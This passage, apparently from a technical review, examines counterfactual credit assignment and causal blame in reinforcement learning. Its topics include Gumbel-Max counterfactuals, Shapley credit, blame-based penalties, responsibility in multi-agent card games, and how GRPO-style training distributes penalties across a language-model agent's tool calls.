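The outcome with the largest log pⱼ + gⱼ occurs, where pⱼ is the probability of outcome j and gⱼ is its noise value. This rule reproduces the required probabilities. To compute a counterfactual, we keep only the noise values that would have produced the recorded outcome, replace the probabilities with those of the alternative action, and find which outcome now has the largest sum. In the example, outcome 2 would have occurred again with probability 0.77 and outcome 4 with probability 0.23.

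Gumbel-Max models give a definite answer for any process with a finite number of outcomes, and they rule out changes in outcome that seem arbitrary. But Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish them from other models with the same probabilities. When there are only two outcomes, stability means that the safer action never causes a loss that the riskier one would have avoided. This assumption always gives the lowest possible value in the table of disks, so it is the most lenient toward the action taken. If both risks are one half, it selects the model in which the same coin decides the outcome of either action.

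Even that result depends on how we describe the outcomes. If the state also records where the agent put the file, "lost from A" and "lost from B" are different outcomes with separate noise. The Gumbel-Max model then treats the two disks as independent coin flips, and the probability that B would have saved the file rises from 0 to one half, even though the disks themselves haven't changed.

The Shapley method of Li and colleagues assumes independent noise for different combinations of state and action, so it chooses independent coins under either description. This makes simulation easy because the method never has to infer noise. But once a simulated run departs from the recorded one, the two no longer share the same noise, so the comparison becomes more variable. Li and colleagues write that the assumption "does not constrain the MDP, only its SCM representation". Every decision process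 has such a representation, so no data from the process could refute the assumption.

The different Shapley credits for the two midnight orders came from the same choice. Stability implies keeping the key order in place, while independence implies letting the agent choose again. Someone could rerun the agent's sampling code with the original random numbers, but the answer might then depend on an accidental detail such as the order in which the code lists the options.

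*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the range of answers across all compatible models instead of selecting one model. The paper proves that simple formulas give the exact range. Without these formulas, the calculation would seem infeasible, because a process with ten states and four actions needs up to 10⁴⁰ values of the noise variable at each step.

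Without further assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful. In one small example, an outcome normally has a probability of 0.6 under the alternative, but its counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-Max model gives 0.65. Lally and colleagues object that the outcome should not become more likely in hindsight, since it was also possible in the recorded run and did not occur. They add a condition, counterfactual monotonicity, that prevents such increases and also prevents the observed outcome from becoming less likely. Together with stability, this condition leaves 0.6 as the only possible value in the example.

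These conditions may be sensible defaults, but they can be false. For example, stability and monotonicity both fail if a surge always destroys exactly one of two disks and the state records only whether the file survived.

The odds are usually estimates too. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) widen the range to allow for this. They then look for the fewest changes to the recorded actions that would have achieved a better expected return under every model that remains possible. This gives trainers a cautious way to identify critical actions, though the guarantee covers only models that satisfy stability and monotonicity.

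### Averages that do not depend on the coins

The uncertainty about single runs disappears from the average effect. Suppose again that A's risk is 0.5 and B's is 0.4, and consider 100 runs in which the agent chose A:

| Model | Lost files B would have saved | Saved files B would have lost | Net files saved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Independent coins | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Least overlap between losses | 50 | 40 | 10 |

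Buesing and colleagues prove in general that if a model has the right probabilities, averaging its counterfactuals over recorded runs gives the same distribution as actually making the change. Oberst and Sontag add that such models differ only in how they divide the average difference among the runs.

A trainer who penalizes only but-for causes can lose this protection. Suppose B is the default and never brings a fine, while choosing A saves 0.2 in costs. A loses on average one more file than B in every ten runs, and each lost file costs 1, so A is better by 0.1. The trainer fines the agent 1 for each loss under A that B would have prevented. Under stability the fine averages 0.1, and the agent rightly chooses A. Under independent coins it averages 0.3, and the agent chooses B. What the agent learns therefore depends on an assumption that no data can test. As with the old disk, the trainer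 can fix this by crediting improvements as well as penalizing harm, because the net penalty is then 0.1 under every model.

Guesses about single runs can still help people find mistakes. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and trained a treatment policy on records that left out glucose levels and diabetes. The new policy was much worse than the one that had produced the records, but standard estimates of its performance were higher, and the counterfactual average was just as high. In about 10 per cent of the runs, the patient had died but the model predicted survival under the new policy. In one of these, the full record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The prediction of survival helped reviewers choose which run to check, although it was not evidence that the patient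 could have lived.

### Restoring the state before an action

A trainer with a simulator can avoid modeling the noise by returning to the moment before an action and trying the alternatives. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, states what this establishes. Let a be the recorded action, a′ an alternative drawn from a stated reference distribution, and z the full state before the action. The quantity to estimate is

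Δ = E[R(a) − R(a′) | z],

where R is the return. The trainer must also specify how the agent continues afterwards, when the run ends, how the return is scored and how the random draws work. If both branches start from the same restored state and follow these rules, the average difference between their returns is an unbiased estimate of Δ, averaged over the states that the trainer chose to test. Using the same random numbers in both branches can make the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates.

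For the disks with equal risks, Δ is 0 no matter how the coins are related. Restoring the state before the surge many times would confirm this, but it would not show whether B would have saved the file in the recorded run. Finding that out would require restoring the surge as well.

The "full state" condition is also hard to meet for a language-model agent. Feeding the recorded text back into the model does not restore the files, web pages and running programs around it, and may not exactly reproduce the model's internal state. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much they differ when nothing has been deliberately changed.

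### When even the sign is unknown

Without a restored state, a trainer may have only the text log, the action and the outcome. Zhang shows with a small example that these can fail to reveal whether an action helps or harms on average. A hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The text before the action is always the same, the agent takes action 1 when Z = 1 and action 0 when Z = 0, and the reward is always 1. Here is one way to fill in the results that nobody observed:

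| | Rewards for actions 1 and 0 if Z = 1 | Rewards for actions 1 and 0 if Z = 0 | Average advantage of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World I | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | +1/2 |
| World II | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | −1/2 |

In World I, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 fails when Z = 1. In World II, action 0 always succeeds and action 1 fails when Z = 0. The agent avoids the failure every time, so both worlds produce identical logs. Always taking action 1 would be safe in World I but fail half the time in World II. The trainer could never determine which world is real by collecting more logs of the same kind.

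The example depends on the agent responding to something missing from the log, such as an image or a tool result that the logging software cut short. An agent that acts only on the logged text and its own random draws meets the condition that da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe, so runs with the same text and different actions allow a fair comparison. But long histories rarely repeat word for word, so the trainer has to decide which ones are similar enough to compare. Restoring the state avoids the problem because it also restores Z, and the trainer can try both actions for each value of Z.

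A trainer can thus estimate an action's average effect from restored states, or from logs that contain everything that influenced the agent's choices. Assigning blame for a single run may take more evidence. The record can be enough when the consequences of the alternative are certain, as when the agent leaves a folder alone. If they depended on chance, the trainer also needs evidence of how the chance events turned out in that run, such as the condition of disk B after the surge.

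## Simulations of agents trained or judged by causal blame

Researchers who build a small simulation write its rules, so they know what caused each outcome. They can check directly whether a method blames the right action, which is seldom possible with records of a real accident. But they also choose which events can happen and what information the method gets about them, and a good result may depend heavily on those choices.

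### The camper and the arsonist

Herlau used a story about a camper named Albert, who wants to light a campfire in a dry forest. He can camp at a safe site or at an unsafe one that is easier to reach, but a fire at the unsafe site will burn down the forest. An arsonist is also at large and will eventually burn it down whatever Albert does. The reward is 10 for camping safely, 20 for camping unsafely and −100 when the forest burns:

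| Choice | Reward for camping | Reward for the fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not camp | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Camp safely | 10 | −100 | −90 |
| Camp unsafely | 20 | −100 | −80 |

An agent that maximizes its return therefore learns to light the unsafe fire. Herlau considers this morally wrong. If Albert burns down the forest, he deserves blame, even though the arsonist would have burned it down later.

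Herlau's method replaces the fixed penalty of 100 with one that depends on blame. It takes three steps when the forest burns:

1. Find the actual causes of the fire in a structural causal model, using an older version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. The candidates are the unsafe campfire and the arsonist's fire.
2. Estimate the agent's blame for each cause, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply −100 by the largest of these values and add the result to the last reward of the run.

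The agent's blame for an event depends on how far its action brought the event forward:

B = 1 − T / T⁺.

T is the expected number of steps from the agent's action to the event, and T⁺ is the longest the agent could have expected to delay the event. If the agent could have delayed an event for 100 steps and instead causes it in one, its blame is 0.99. The agent learns these times from experience.

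Herlau uses time rather than probability because the agent can burn down the forest before the arsonist gets the chance. Under a measure based on probability, the agent would misleadingly appear to control whether the arsonist strikes. Nothing the agent does makes the arsonist strike sooner, so under the time-based measure the agent's blame for the arson stays close to zero.

T⁺ also carries over from earlier steps, so careful actions do not erase the blame for an earlier reckless one. The blame disappears if the agent makes the situation safe again. In Herlau's example, a habitually reckless driver who has an accident on a day of careful driving should not be blamed for that accident.

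In the simulation, the arsonist had a 10 per cent chance of burning down the forest at each step. Herlau compared the method with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the expected return of each action in each state and mostly chooses the best one. After training 50 agents with each method, Herlau tested every agent on 100 runs:

| | Agent's actions always work | Agent's actions sometimes fail |
|---|---|---|
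| Average return, Q-learning | −80.0 | −82.3 |
| Average return, blame method | −90.0 | −90.6 |
| Blame for the unsafe campfire | 0.989 | 0.741 |
| Blame for the arsonist's fire | 0.002 | 0.016 |

The agents trained on blame score lower because they camp safely and these returns use the original rewards. With the altered penalty, the unsafe site is worth 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 and the safe site is worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The estimates of blame do not have to be very accurate. The unsafe site offers only 10 more, so a blame of a little over 0.1 would be enough to make the agent camp safely.

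### How much the designer supplied

The causal question was easier in the simulation than in the story. When the agent burns down the forest, the run usually ends before the arsonist acts, so the causal model includes no arson. In that model, the forest would have survived without the campfire, so the campfire passes the but-for test. The experiment therefore reaches the intuitive verdict in a case of preemption by leaving out the backup cause, the arsonist who would have burned the forest later.

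Herlau also wrote the causal model by hand, including the rule that links each state of the simulation to the model's variables. The agent only had to learn which events it could influence. A designer who can list "unsafe campfire" as a variable could also penalize it directly, and any penalty above 10 would have made the agent camp safely. Herlau accepts that suitably changing the reward would work, but argues that a causal analysis should determine the change. The experiment did not compare the two approaches.

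The blame method lowers the agent's score by 10 points per run and does not save the forest. The method would be more useful if the agent later worked in a forest with no arsonist. There, an agent in the habit of lighting unsafe fires would destroy a forest that would otherwise have survived, until further training corrected the habit.

Herlau's principle is that an agent is to blame for the outcomes of events it causes, and not for the outcomes of other events. Suppose that Albert could also call a ranger, who would stop the arsonist, and that the call costs 5:

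| Choice | Original reward | Penalty only for a fire the agent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Camp safely, call the ranger | 5 | 5 |
| Camp safely, do not call | −90 | 10 |
| Camp unsafely, do not call | −80 | −80 |

With the original reward, the best choice is to call the ranger. An agent penalized only for fires it causes lets the forest burn instead, because calling would reduce its reward.

Herlau's formula seems less strict than the principle. It compares the action taken with the one that would delay an event the longest. Calling the ranger would delay the arson, so an agent that did not call would get some blame for it. The experiment did not test this because it included no such action. The formula also ignores duty, so a passing hiker who failed to call the ranger would get as much blame as a guard whose job was to watch for fires.

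### Two requirements for causes in a sequence of actions

Herlau's agent acted alone, apart from the arsonist. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* examines teams whose members respond to what they observe. The paper draws two requirements from its stories about assassins, which came up earlier:

- **Counterfactual eligibility.** An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the changed run. This excludes the assassin's decision not to poison the water a second time.
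- **Actual cause-witness minimality.** No smaller combination of actions may also form a cause and its conditions. This excludes the bodyguard, who counts as a cause only in combination with the poisoned wine, which is already a cause by itself.

The but-for test can violate the first requirement, and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition can violate both. The paper's own information-state definition satisfies both by construction.

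Ranking possible worlds by how normal they are does not solve the bodyguard's case. The assassin watches where the antidote goes and poisons the other drink, so a world with both in the same drink is abnormal. If we exclude that world, the bodyguard is no longer a cause of the death, but the death is left without any cause. The assassin is no longer a cause either, because we can only show that poisoning the wine mattered by imagining the poison in the drink with the antidote.

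The new definition still needs such rankings of worlds to exclude some results that seem wrong, as in another of the paper's examples. An assassin poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing the bodyguard put an antidote in it, and the victim survives. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival because, with the poison held fixed, the victim would have died without it. This seems wrong, because the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without the antidote. The information-state definition gives the same answer. The bodyguard had the same information in both worlds, so the antidote is the cause and the poisoning becomes a condition.

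### Who lost the card game

To find out how often the definitions disagree outside such stories, the paper used a team version of Goofspiel, a card game. Each of the four players starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, the top card of a shuffled deck becomes the prize, and each player plays one card. The team whose cards have the higher total wins the prize, and the team with the most points after N rounds wins the game. Two agents followed simple fixed rules against two opponents who played partly at random. The paper examined which of the agents' actions caused their team not to win.

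Even in a short game, the outcome had many causes. In one example with five cards each, the prizes appeared in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and every player always played the card that matched the prize, so the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Under the new definition, 19 combinations of causes, alternative actions and conditions explained the draw. For example, one agent could have won by playing its 1 instead of its 5 in the first round. The team would have given up the biggest prize but kept a strong card for later.

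Which agent was more responsible depends on how responsibility is measured, even with the same game, the same definition of a cause and the same 19 combinations. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the first agent has a responsibility of 1, because changing one of its actions was enough to win the game, and the second has 1/2. Under the paper's own measure, explained below, the two are equally responsible if each cause is counted once. Also counting the different alternative actions and conditions gradually shifts most of the responsibility to the second agent.

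The main test covered 50 games that the agents failed to win at each size from four to eight cards per player. With six cards, the two agents took 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counted two or more actions that failed the eligibility requirement as parts of causes, and the but-for test counted three or more. The Halpern-Pearl definition also typically produced at least four causes that failed the minimality requirement, in games that mostly had 13 or more causes. Requiring the definition to use as few conditions as possible removed many of these failures, but not all.

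Correcting the failures changed the two agents' responsibility, and the largest total change was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on how responsibility was calculated. The largest possible total is 200 per cent, because each agent's responsibility lies between 0 and 1. These figures come from the game with the largest change under each method, chosen to show how unfair the result could be, so a typical game may have changed much less. With Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, correcting for minimality made a difference in only one of the 250 games.

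The violation counts show that the choice of definition matters in an ordinary game, where nobody designed the situation as a counterexample. They do not measure how often the older definitions were wrong, because a violation here is a disagreement with requirements that the paper proposed. The calculation also used information that an investigator would lack, including both agents' policies and the random numbers behind every chance event.

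### Removing the reward for persistence

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, an agent can reduce its responsibility by being ready to do more harm, a loophole described earlier. Let k be the number of actions we must change to prevent the outcome, including the conditions. Of these, let m be the agent's actions in the cause and w be its actions among the conditions. The older measure is m / k, and the paper replaces it with

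m / (k − w).

For the assassin who would try again, k = 2, m = 1 and w = 1, so the responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1.

The paper then averages this fraction over all the causes it finds, with weights that the user can choose. Chockler and Halpern's measure uses only the cause that gives the agent the highest value. Averaging reflects how often an agent could have changed the outcome, but it can also dilute responsibility. Suppose two agents each miss a chance to copy the contract, and either copy would have saved it. Each miss is a cause by itself, so each agent has a responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's measure. With equal weights, the average is only 1/2, because each agent took part in one of the two causes. With ten such agents, it is 1/10. If a trainer used these numbers as penalties, each agent would have less reason to make a copy as more of the other agents failed to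 make one.

### Finding the causes without checking everything

Checking every possible set of changed actions quickly becomes impractical. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* treats the problem as a search. The program selects a step, an agent and an alternative action, then either tests that change or adds another. If a set of changes reverses the outcome, the program can skip every larger set that contains it, because those larger sets would not be minimal. It also decides where to look next based on the results so far, including how close each change came to winning the game.

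The paper tested the method on team Goofspiel and two other card games, Euchre and Spades, considering at most four changes at a time. With ten cards per player, it needed no more than these numbers of simulated game steps to find the exact responsibilities:

| Game | New search | Checking every set |
|---|---|---|
| Euchre | 420,000 | More than 10 billion |
| Spades | 350,000 | Up to 6.2 billion |

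In the largest version of Goofspiel, with 13 cards each, finding the exact responsibilities required too much computation, so the paper compared the search's results with lower bounds on them. The search reached those bounds in 96 per cent of its runs, but the true responsibilities may have been higher.

The results were worse when the program did not know the random numbers behind the game. In that case, it drew ten sets of random numbers consistent with the recorded game, calculated the agents' responsibilities for each set, and averaged them. The larger of the two agents' errors was at most 0.25 in more than three-quarters of the runs, though an error of 0.25 is substantial on a scale from 0 to 1. In many games, more computing would not have removed the error, because the record did not contain enough information about what the opponents would have done after a different move.

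Even this test made the program's task easier, because the paper used the same Gumbel-Max model of chance to generate the games and to infer the random numbers. As the example of the two disks showed, other models can fit the same data and give different answers about a particular run. An investigator who chose the wrong model could make larger errors and be unable to detect them.

### Training over long delays

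The programs in these card games only judged policies that someone else had written. The credit assignment experiments test whether better attribution helps an agent learn. Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA, which estimates how much each action changed the chance of a reward, on a task in which the agent must pick up a key and later use it to open a door, and is rewarded only after the door opens. When they increased the distance between the key and the door, COCOA still performed well, while hindsight credit assignment and other standard methods got worse.

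The environment was small enough for Meulemans and colleagues to calculate the exact gradient, the direction in which training should change the policy. They could therefore check whether COCOA learned better because its updates were more accurate. Its updates had less bias and less random variation than those of the other methods. With a real system, a trainer would usually see only that one agent learned faster than another.

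They also built a branching environment in which they could control how much each state revealed about the agent's earlier actions. When every path led to a different state, the updates from hindsight credit assignment varied as much as those from REINFORCE, which gives every action the same signal. The variation fell as more paths led to the same states. Adding unnecessary detail to COCOA's description of a reward made its updates vary more. These results matched the earlier mathematics in a somewhat more general setting than the proof covers.

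### Skill and luck

Li and colleagues tested counterfactual Shapley credit on a task that separates skill from luck. The agent's first action chooses one of two branches. On the skill branch, the reward is 1 if the last action is right and 0 otherwise. On the luck branch, the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. An agent that knows the right last action should choose the skill branch, where it gets a reward of 1 instead of an average of 0.5.

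In the training version, each run had 100 steps and the agent had up to 3,000 runs to learn. Li and colleagues compared their method, Shapley credit, with PPO, REINFORCE and eight other methods of assigning credit, including COCOA. PPO is a widely used method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Without added noise, several of these methods did as well as Shapley credit or better. When random noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, Shapley credit succeeded more often than any of them.

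Over 100 steps, this noise adds up to a standard deviation of about 30 in the return, which is large compared with the difference of 0.5 between the two branches. Li and colleagues attribute their advantage to the recorded and simulated runs sharing the same noise, which cancels when they subtract one return from the other. They acknowledge that this works less well once the simulated run leaves the recorded states.

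It is less clear that the method separates skill from luck in a single run. Consider a version in which both branches pay at the end and the policy chooses every action at random. The simulation rules described earlier give the following credits:

| Recorded run | First action | Last action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, reward 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Luck branch, reward 1 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| Luck branch, reward 0 | −3/16 | −3/16 |

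Li and colleagues report that the last action on the luck branch gets zero credit, and that the first action gets more credit in a successful run on the skill branch than on the luck branch. Both statements are true on average over runs on the luck branch, because its wins and losses cancel out. But in a single lucky win, the last action gets credit because changing it makes the simulator toss the coin again, and the first action gets more credit than it does in a skillful win. A trainer can rely on the average over many runs, but someone trying to explain a single run would get the wrong answer.

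In a second, even noisier task, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward. The right action raised that reward by 1 on average, while the noise in every reward had a standard deviation of 10. Agents trained with Shapley credit learned the right action in all runs, compared with about 58 per cent of runs for REINFORCE and 5 per cent for PPO. Li and colleagues attribute PPO's failure partly to its limit on the size of updates, which prevented useful changes when the estimates were noisy. The gap between Shapley credit and PPO is therefore not due only to how each method assigns credit.

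### The combination lock

The combination lock tests whether an agent can learn from a reward that comes only after a long series of correct actions. At each step, the correct action moves the agent forward without any reward. The other action ends the run with less than half the reward for finishing. Li and colleagues used locks with 5 to 25 steps. An agent that chooses at random would open a 25-step lock about once in 34 million attempts, so every agent began with one successful run in memory. The experiment therefore tested only whether a method could learn from a known success.

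Shapley credit was the only method that still worked on locks longer than ten steps. But it needed a second technique, which stores past runs and replays those whose actions received large credits. Without replay, the growing number of failed runs crowded out the one successful run, and the agent did not learn the longer locks. Replay alone was not enough either, since PPO with the same kind of replay also failed.

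The method simulated 16 variations of each recorded run, so it used up to 17 times as many steps per run as the other methods. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it needed fewer recorded runs but did not save simulation overall. On the skill and luck task, one variation per run was enough. The method used twice as many steps per run there but needed at most a quarter as many runs, so it used about half as many steps in total.

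Performance on the lock also fell as the lock got longer. The method estimates credit by replacing random groups of actions, and almost any replacement on a long lock leads to failure. Most simulated runs therefore return nothing and give little information about individual steps. A harmful outcome that requires a long series of specific actions would cause the same difficulty.

### A key, a door and two reference policies

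Li and colleagues did not train an agent on another of their tasks, called DoorKey. They took one successful run of 13 steps and calculated the credit for each action. The agent moves on a grid of five squares by five, where it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. They calculated the credits twice, with different reference policies supplying the replacement actions:

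| Part of the run | Reference: random actions | Reference: shortest path, ignoring walls |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through the first room | About equal credit | Credit where the reference would act differently |
| Picking up the key | About the same as unlocking the door | About the same as unlocking the door |
| Walking to the goal after unlocking | Gradually less credit | Almost none |

When the reference policy acts at random, nearly every step gets credit, since a random agent would probably have got each one wrong. Credit is lower after the door opens because even a random agent sometimes reaches a nearby goal. The second reference policy can walk to the goal but cannot handle keys and doors, so credit goes to the actions that deal with keys and doors and not to the walking steps.

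Both sets of numbers are correct, but they use different reference policies. Li and colleagues describe their credits as relative to the reference policy, and during training they use the agent's own policy as the reference. A court would compare the action with a standard of conduct, reasonable care. If a trainer compares a harmful action with what a careless agent usually does, the action may receive little penalty, because the replacement would often have caused the same harm. A reference policy that takes proper care would give a larger penalty. The simulation can calculate both penalties but can't determine which one the trainer should use.

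In both sets, picking up the key gets about as much credit as unlocking the door, although it happens five steps earlier and brings no immediate reward. Discounting undervalues early but essential actions like this one.

Li and colleagues also graded their method and earlier ones against the four criteria described above and a fifth, that credits must add up to the whole effect. Only theirs met all five. Since they designed the method around these criteria, the comparison is weaker evidence in its favor than the training results are.

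DoorKey has only 400 possible states, so a simulated run can easily return to a recorded state and share its noise again. That would be much rarer in a company's file store, where even a renamed folder can keep the two runs from reaching the same state. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the method on standard video games or simulated robots.

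## What happens when language-model agents are penalized for a whole failed run

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. When the model works as an agent, some of its tokens form calls to tools such as a search engine or a file system. The model reads the tool's output and then writes its next turn. These runs can be long. In a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Trainers often score a run like this only once, at the end.

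### One advantage for every token

A common method for training on such scores is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The trainer has the agent attempt the same task several times, scores each run and computes

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where Rᵢ is the score of run i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Every token that the model wrote in run i gets the advantage Aᵢ. The group's mean serves as the baseline, so the trainer does not have to estimate the value of any intermediate state.

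Suppose the file-store agent does its afternoon's work four times and loses the contract in the fourth run. The mean score is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43:

| Run | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.73 |

In the fourth run, renaming the photographs and writing the honest summary get the same advantage as the purge and the deletion, −1.73. This penalty applies to the whole trajectory, and its size depends on how the other runs went. If the agent loses the contract in all four runs, or in none, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the policy.

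A harmless action's penalties and rewards cancel on average, but this may take many runs. Zhang considers a single score per run a crude approximation that works for shorter runs. In a long failed run, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct calls after it.

### When tool calls get more blame than credit

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines how these penalties add up across tool calls in a multi-turn version of GRPO, which counts each run's score once per turn when computing μ and σ. The advantages in a group therefore sum to zero when weighted by turns, but they don't sum to zero over the tokens that form tool calls.

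With a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total advantage of all tool-call tokens in a group is

M σ (m⁺ − m⁻),

where M is the number of turns in the group, and m⁺ and m⁻ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect runs. The total is negative exactly when the incorrect runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn, even if most of the runs are correct.

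For example, suppose three runs call a tool once and then answer correctly. The fourth calls it four times, because the calls keep failing, and then answers wrongly. Each call takes 20 tokens, and each call or answer takes one turn:

| | Three correct runs | One incorrect run |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 2 each | 5 |
| Tool-call tokens | 20 each | 80 |
| Advantage per token | +0.91 | −1.10 |
| Total for tool-call tokens | +55 | −88 |

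Three-quarters of the runs used the tool successfully, yet the tool-call tokens have a total advantage of −33.

In real runs, models tend to try again when a tool call fails. The study found that a tool call was more likely after a failed call than after a successful one, and that retries were more common in incorrect runs for all four models it examined. If a retry works but the agent later makes a reasoning mistake, the retry gets the same negative advantage as the failed call.

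Run length also matters because this version of GRPO averages over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long runs more weight than short ones. In the study, longer runs tended to have lower tool credit per token. In 73.6 per cent of batches, the total credit for tool calls was positive when every run had equal weight but negative under the token average.

In the study, these patterns appeared while a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a reference model without tools. The model kept calling its tool about as often as before, but a smaller share of the calls ran successfully.

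### What would average out

A negative total does not necessarily mean that training discourages tool calls. Suppose that after a failed call, the agent retries 80 per cent of the time and otherwise gives up. Retrying leads to a correct answer 40 per cent of the time and giving up 10 per cent, and the group's mean score is 0.75. Before division by σ, the average advantage is −0.35 for retrying and −0.65 for giving up. Both are negative because the agent was already doing worse than average when it made the choice. The expected update to the log-odds of retrying is

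0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.35) + 0.2 × (−0.8) × (−0.65) = +0.048,

so on average, training makes retries more likely.

In a small batch, the result can be the opposite. If the batch contains eight failed calls, the agent has a 17 per cent chance of retrying after all of them. The update then penalizes retrying, with no penalty for giving up to offset it. Larger batches would reduce this variance, but it can still do lasting damage because the next batch of runs comes from the changed policy.

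The effect of length is harder to classify. REINFORCE sums over the actions in a run, so a longer run should contribute more terms. Averaging over all the tokens in a large batch preserves this and mainly changes the size of the update. Giving every run equal weight distorts the update more. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), standard GRPO does this by dividing each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a failed 1,000-token response then gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a failed 100-token response gets, and more data does not remove the difference. The tool-credit study shows that the token average lowers the total for tool calls, but it does not show that the lower total is wrong.

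Normalization subtracts the group's mean score, which includes the run's own score, so the expected update is too small. With four runs it is three-quarters of the right size, but the factor is the same for every action. Dividing by σ also introduces an error in the update's direction. *REINFORCE++* (2025) proves that the normalized advantage is biased in any finite group, and *SocialRL* (2026) calculates that the error in direction is inversely proportional to the size of the group.

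That result concerns one task at a time. Across tasks, dividing by σ changes how much each task counts, however large the groups are. A task that goes wrong in 1 per cent of runs has a σ of about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a task that goes wrong half the time, so the division makes the rarer failure count five times as much relative to the common one. A trainer worried about rare harm might welcome this, but training no longer optimizes the original objective.

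*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing advantages by σ, the standard deviation of rewards within a group, as a way to adapt the size of each step. But *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that this division made models overconfident when they predicted outcomes that depended on chance, and that the advantages were approximately unbiased without it. Dr. GRPO, a variant, removes both this division and the division by length, which increases variance.

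### The correction and its gains

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes a correction with three parts:

- **Raising the total.** If tool-call tokens have a negative average advantage in a group, the method adds the same amount to each of them to bring the average up to zero. In the example above, it adds 0.23, so the failed run's calls get −0.86 instead of −1.10.
- **Comparing tool use with direct answers.** If runs that used a tool scored better on a task than runs that did not, the method increases the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call, and lowers that of the tokens that open a direct answer. If they scored worse, it does the reverse.
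- **Replaying good calls.** The model also practices reproducing tool calls from earlier correct runs.

Once the agent has started writing a tool call, adding the same amount to every possible next token does not change the expected update. It does change the update where the call begins, because a direct answer gets no such addition. The first part of the correction therefore favors tool use by design, and may also reduce noise.

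The method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.6 to 33.2 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9 to 43.5 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model. Before the correction, the smaller model did barely better than one trained without tools, which scored 28.3 per cent. The method also raised the smaller model's success rate in a simulated web shop from 56.8 to 67.2 per cent.

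Removing any one of the method's three parts lowered the smaller model's average accuracy in mathematics by about three points. One of those parts, replay, does not change how the method assigns blame for a failure, so the gains cannot be credited to better attribution alone.

### What other methods compare a step with

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Of these, 56 propose a method for assigning credit, and 31 of those deal at least partly with agents. Zhang groups the methods by technique and by the size of the unit that gets credit. These methods also differ in what they compare a step with, which determines what their credits mean.

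The trainer can compare actions most directly by restoring the state before a step and trying the alternatives, as described earlier. This is easiest for a written solution to a mathematics problem, where the text so far is usually enough to continue from. Of 42 papers that Zhang examined closely, 19 included a way to handle limits on such replay.

A method called GiGPO relies on several runs reaching the same state, so it does not need to restore one. It groups the steps at which the agent saw exactly the same observation, then compares how well the runs went from there. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites success rates of 86.7 per cent for GiGPO and 72.8 per cent for GRPO on simulated household tasks.

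An agent can see the same thing in two runs that differ in ways that affect the outcome. In the file store, the agent might see the same list of folders in both runs but have purged the backups in only one. If it then deleted a folder in one run and kept it in the other, comparing the outcomes would confuse the effect of the deletion with the effect of the purge.

In the same paper's own experiments on the household tasks, whole-run credit alone reached 85.9 per cent and step-level credit alone reached 84.6 per cent. An equal mixture of the two reached 93.1 per cent, and a mixture that varied from step to step reached 96.9 per cent. In these experiments, step-level credit improved on whole-run credit only when the two were combined.

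In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) train a model to predict the chance of a correct final answer. They divide each run into segments, such as writing a search query or extracting information from the results, and credit each segment with the change in that prediction. This is temporal-difference learning with λ = 0, applied to segments instead of single tokens. A useful search can therefore get positive credit even if the agent misreads the results and gets negative credit for that step.

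On three search benchmarks, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy 6.7 points above that of the best comparison method. On questions the model could answer unaided, it also used tools 53 per cent less often than it did with one of the comparison methods. But when a search returns poor results by chance, the prediction also falls, and the method penalizes the query for it. Zhang counts such predictions as proxies for a causal effect unless someone checks them against actual continuations.

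### Would the answer have been right without the call?

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, apply something close to the but-for test. Their agents answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image. During training, the method makes the agent give an answer just before it uses the tool, and another after it has studied the result. The two answers determine which parts of the run get credit or blame for the final answer:

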